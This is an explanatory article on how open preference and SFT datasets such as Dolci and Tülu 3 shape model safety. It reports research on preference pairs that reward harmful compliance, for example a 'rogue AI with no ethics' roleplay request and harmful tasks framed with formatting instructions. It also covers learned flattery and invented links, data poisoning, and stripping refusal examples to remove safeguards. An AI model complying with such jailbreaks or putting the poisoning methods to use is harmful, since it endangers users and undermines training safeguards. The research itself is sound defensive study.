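The most serious prediction was that Dolci would make models more willing to help with harmful requests. In some clusters, the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused, often because the request was presented as fiction. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the user tells the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a dealer for a certain substance.

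The way Ai2 built the pairs may explain why some of them reward compliance over refusal. Many use delta learning, which treats a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's. If the stronger model complies and the weaker one refuses, the pair rewards compliance even though nobody has judged which response was safer.

Training had the predicted effect on four models. The first three in this table used Dolci's preference data and the last used Tülu 3's. The figures are average rates of harmful responses on a set of safety benchmarks:

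| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After DPO without the worst 5% of pairs | After DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

For the filtering in the fourth column, Bhalla and colleagues used a simpler tool than the sparse autoencoder. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between harmful and harmless requests, and used it to score how much each answer resembles a refusal. They then removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer's score most exceeded the chosen answer's.

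Reward shaping keeps every pair but changes how strongly each one affects the model. The loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta_\theta + \lambda (s^{+} - s^{-})\big)$$

where $\beta\Delta_\theta$ is the usual DPO margin between the two answers, $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\lambda$ is a negative number. Suppose $\lambda$ is −2 and the rejected answer's refusal score is two points higher. The added term is then 4. At the start of training the margin is zero, so $\sigma(4)$ is 0.98, and the loss treats the pair as almost fully learned. The push towards compliance falls from 0.5, its normal strength at that point, to about 0.02. For a pair that rewards refusing by the same amount, the push rises to 0.98.

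Goodfire presents the corrected training as an improvement in both safety and performance. General accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary DPO, but reward shaping reversed DPO's gains in the models' willingness to answer harmless requests. Llama answered 88.8% of one set of harmless requests after SFT, 98.8% after DPO, and 84.4% with reward shaping. It answered 96.0% with filtering, which makes filtering the better compromise in this case. For the two smaller models, the researchers reported the best of several settings, so a developer who tries only one should expect somewhat weaker results.

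### Narrower habits

The version that starts from the subject of the request found changes that few developers would think to test. Dolci rewarded praise for people asking confused questions about physics. It also rewarded a peculiar kind of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Bhalla and colleagues wrote 100 test requests for each of four such habits and tried to prevent Llama 3.1 8B from learning them:

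| Habit | After SFT | After DPO | Best result with filtering | Best result with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
| Crude fan fiction, average score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | Not given |
| Invented web links on sensitive subjects | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Praise for the user in physics, average score | 1.32 | 2.18 | Not given | 1.80 |

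Filtering had little effect, and only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Even after the researchers removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained links, the model invented over nine times as many links as it had before DPO. For the fan fiction, they later found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, which they had not filtered.

### Tracing one failure in OLMo 2

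An earlier study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, started from a known failure in OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied when the request included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri collected 150 requests of this kind for which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied. For each one, they ran both responses through the SFT model and subtracted its average internal activity on the refusal from its average activity on the compliant answer. They averaged these differences to get a direction that represents the failure. They then calculated the same difference between the chosen and rejected answers in each of 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences aligned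 with that direction.

In most of the pairs at the top, the chosen answer complied with a crude or insulting request, such as one for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The chosen answers in the pairs at the bottom were refusals, some of them excessive, such as one that declined to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme.

The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated the DPO training each time. They measured harmful responses to 120 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M that combined a harmful task with a formatting instruction:

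| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in the highest-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not make the model worse at mathematics, following instructions or handling harmless requests, but swapping the labels slightly lowered its mathematics score. Goodfire takes the success of swapping as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled. That is a fair description of some pairs, but people will disagree about others, such as those that depend on whether a model should write a mocking poem.

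The third result was possible only because Ai2 records which model wrote each answer. It suggests that a few source models caused most of the problem, so a developer who mixes several teachers should keep these records. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time, excluding the cost of building the probe, compared with about $500 for having GPT-5-mini read it.

### When filtering fails

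Finding the right examples does not always let a developer remove an unwanted habit. Rosser and Lee tested this approach in 2026 on Olmo 3's SFT data, and it mostly failed.

Researchers took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after midtraining and trained it on about 25,000 examples from Dolci's reasoning data. They then studied seven of its behaviours, including its use of bold text, its habit of presenting both sides of an argument, a liberal political lean, and refusals. For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples in several ways, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For comparison, they also removed the same number of examples at random.

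Refusals were the only behavior that fell clearly further when the researchers removed the examples that seemed most responsible for it than when they removed examples at random. About 0.2% of the examples tell users that their feelings or concerns are valid, but the model said this just as often after the researchers removed the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used bold text.

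The ranking methods outperformed random removal in a separate test. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and a model trained on the mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing a random half of the data lowered this to 13.9%. Removing the half selected by a judge model lowered it to zero, compared with 2.7% for a simple probe and 6.1% for a method based on Goodfire's. The ranking that performed best for Goodfire was therefore not the best here.

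In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model only on programming problems, and nearly all the behaviours still appeared, though some were weaker. The exception was refusing, which did not increase until they added back the examples that their methods had linked to refusals. These results suggest that any SFT data that puts the model into the role of an assistant also brings out the habits that go with the role. The model had probably already learned how assistants typically write, because Olmo 3's midtraining data includes instruction data such as Tülu 3.

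In this small study, the researchers trained with LoRA on a 1% sample of the data. Only 49% of the resulting model's responses were usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 model. This run only brought out habits the model already had, but a full training run might teach it new ones.

### Reconciling the results

Both groups succeeded with refusals and had trouble with most other habits, so their findings differ less than their headlines suggest. Refusing seems unusually easy to control. It is a distinct type of response, it depends heavily on specific examples, and a simple measurement of a model's internal activity can detect it.

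The type of training matters too. From an SFT example, the model learns everything in the answer at once, including its tone, format and point of view. In a preference pair, whatever the two answers share largely cancels out, so the model learns something narrower that is easier to find and remove. This could explain the different results for formatting. Bhalla and colleagues brought bold text and emojis back to roughly their level before DPO, by leaving the relevant tokens out of the loss or by reward shaping, whereas Rosser and Lee were trying to remove a habit that probably existed before the training they could change.

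Neither explanation covers every case. The invented links appeared almost entirely during DPO, yet removing thousands of examples with links barely helped. The habit of validating feelings also seemed to develop during SFT, and it persisted after filtering. Perhaps the model learns a broader lesson in these cases, such as that a good answer looks well supported, and learns it from many examples without links too.

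Measurements of Olmo 3 7B's values at each stage of training are consistent with this idea that what a model learns is spread across the data. Each of 43,960 questions put two of 265 values in conflict, and a judge model scored which one the answer favoured. The resulting ranking of values changed most during SFT and DPO and least during reinforcement learning. SFT strengthened cautious values, such as concern for a reader's age, and DPO weakened them again. Much of this may reflect the change in refusals, since refusing is often the strongest way to express a cautious value.

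The average direction of a dataset partly predicted which values would rise or fall, and 1% of the examples gave nearly the same prediction as all of them. If so small a sample is enough, the effect doesn't come from a few examples that could be removed. Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini's confusion about the date suggests that in such cases, adding better answers works better than deleting bad ones.

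### What openness makes possible

Researchers could not have run any of these experiments on a model whose alignment data is private. Finding a pair that rewards a harmful answer requires both answers and the label, and proving that the pair matters requires the model from just before DPO. Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers, told Ai2 (2026) that "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect.

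Both organisations stand to gain from this account. Goodfire is building the method into Silico, a product for companies that train models, and Ai2 was describing the benefits of its own data. But the data is public, so sceptics can check the main claims, and Rosser and Lee have published less flattering results about the same family of datasets.

Open data also helps researchers determine what caused an improvement. Ettinger and colleagues point out that most research on reinforcement learning starts from models with private pretraining data. If that data contains the test questions, even training with meaningless rewards can appear to work. They therefore released a version of Dolci for reinforcement learning after removing anything that overlaps with Olmo 3's earlier training data.

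Open alignment datasets help groups with less money, but computing power is still expensive. Ai2 reports that the company Domyn used Dolci's preference pairs to train a small model, whose score on a graduate-level science test rose by 10.1 points. This result comes from a testimonial and does not show that Dolci worked better than another dataset would have. Training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU hour. The stages that use alignment data took about nine of those days and would cost up to $440,000 at the same rate. Rosser and Lee used a 1% sample because they could not afford more.

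### What openness costs

Published data can help people remove safeguards. A ranking that finds the examples that weaken refusals also finds the examples that teach a model to refuse, and anyone can leave those out, as the experiment with programming problems shows. The added risk is probably small for a model with open weights, because people can already remove its safeguards. It would be larger for a company that keeps its model closed, because attackers could see from the data which kinds of harmful request the training had missed.

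Tampering is a further risk. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote about 5% of Dolci's SFT answers and replaced about 5% of its preference pairs to favor a style that mentions goblins. The model trained on this data mentioned goblins in half of its answers to ordinary test questions. Users can detect an altered copy of a public dataset if they think to compare it with the original.

Benchmark contamination, where test questions leak into training data, is harder to contain. After DPO on Dolci, Llama 3.1 8B could name a benchmark from its description three times as often as before. This makes its test scores harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that the model had been trained on the answers. Open datasets also include data from one another, so a leaked question in Tülu 3 can pass into Dolci and then into any model trained on it. Private datasets may contain just as many leaked questions, but other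 people can search the open ones, and Ai2 publishes software for doing so.

The most obvious drawback of publishing alignment data is that it helps competitors. Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 78.1 on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 70.9 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, whose training data is private. Olmo did worse on general knowledge and chat. Any competitor can now use the data that produced these results. A non-profit such as Ai2 wants this, but a company that sells access to its models does not. Publishing would also expose the company's mistakes. Ai2's preference data is now known to reward harmful answers and stories about dead fish, while companies with private data may have made similar errors that outsiders can't find.
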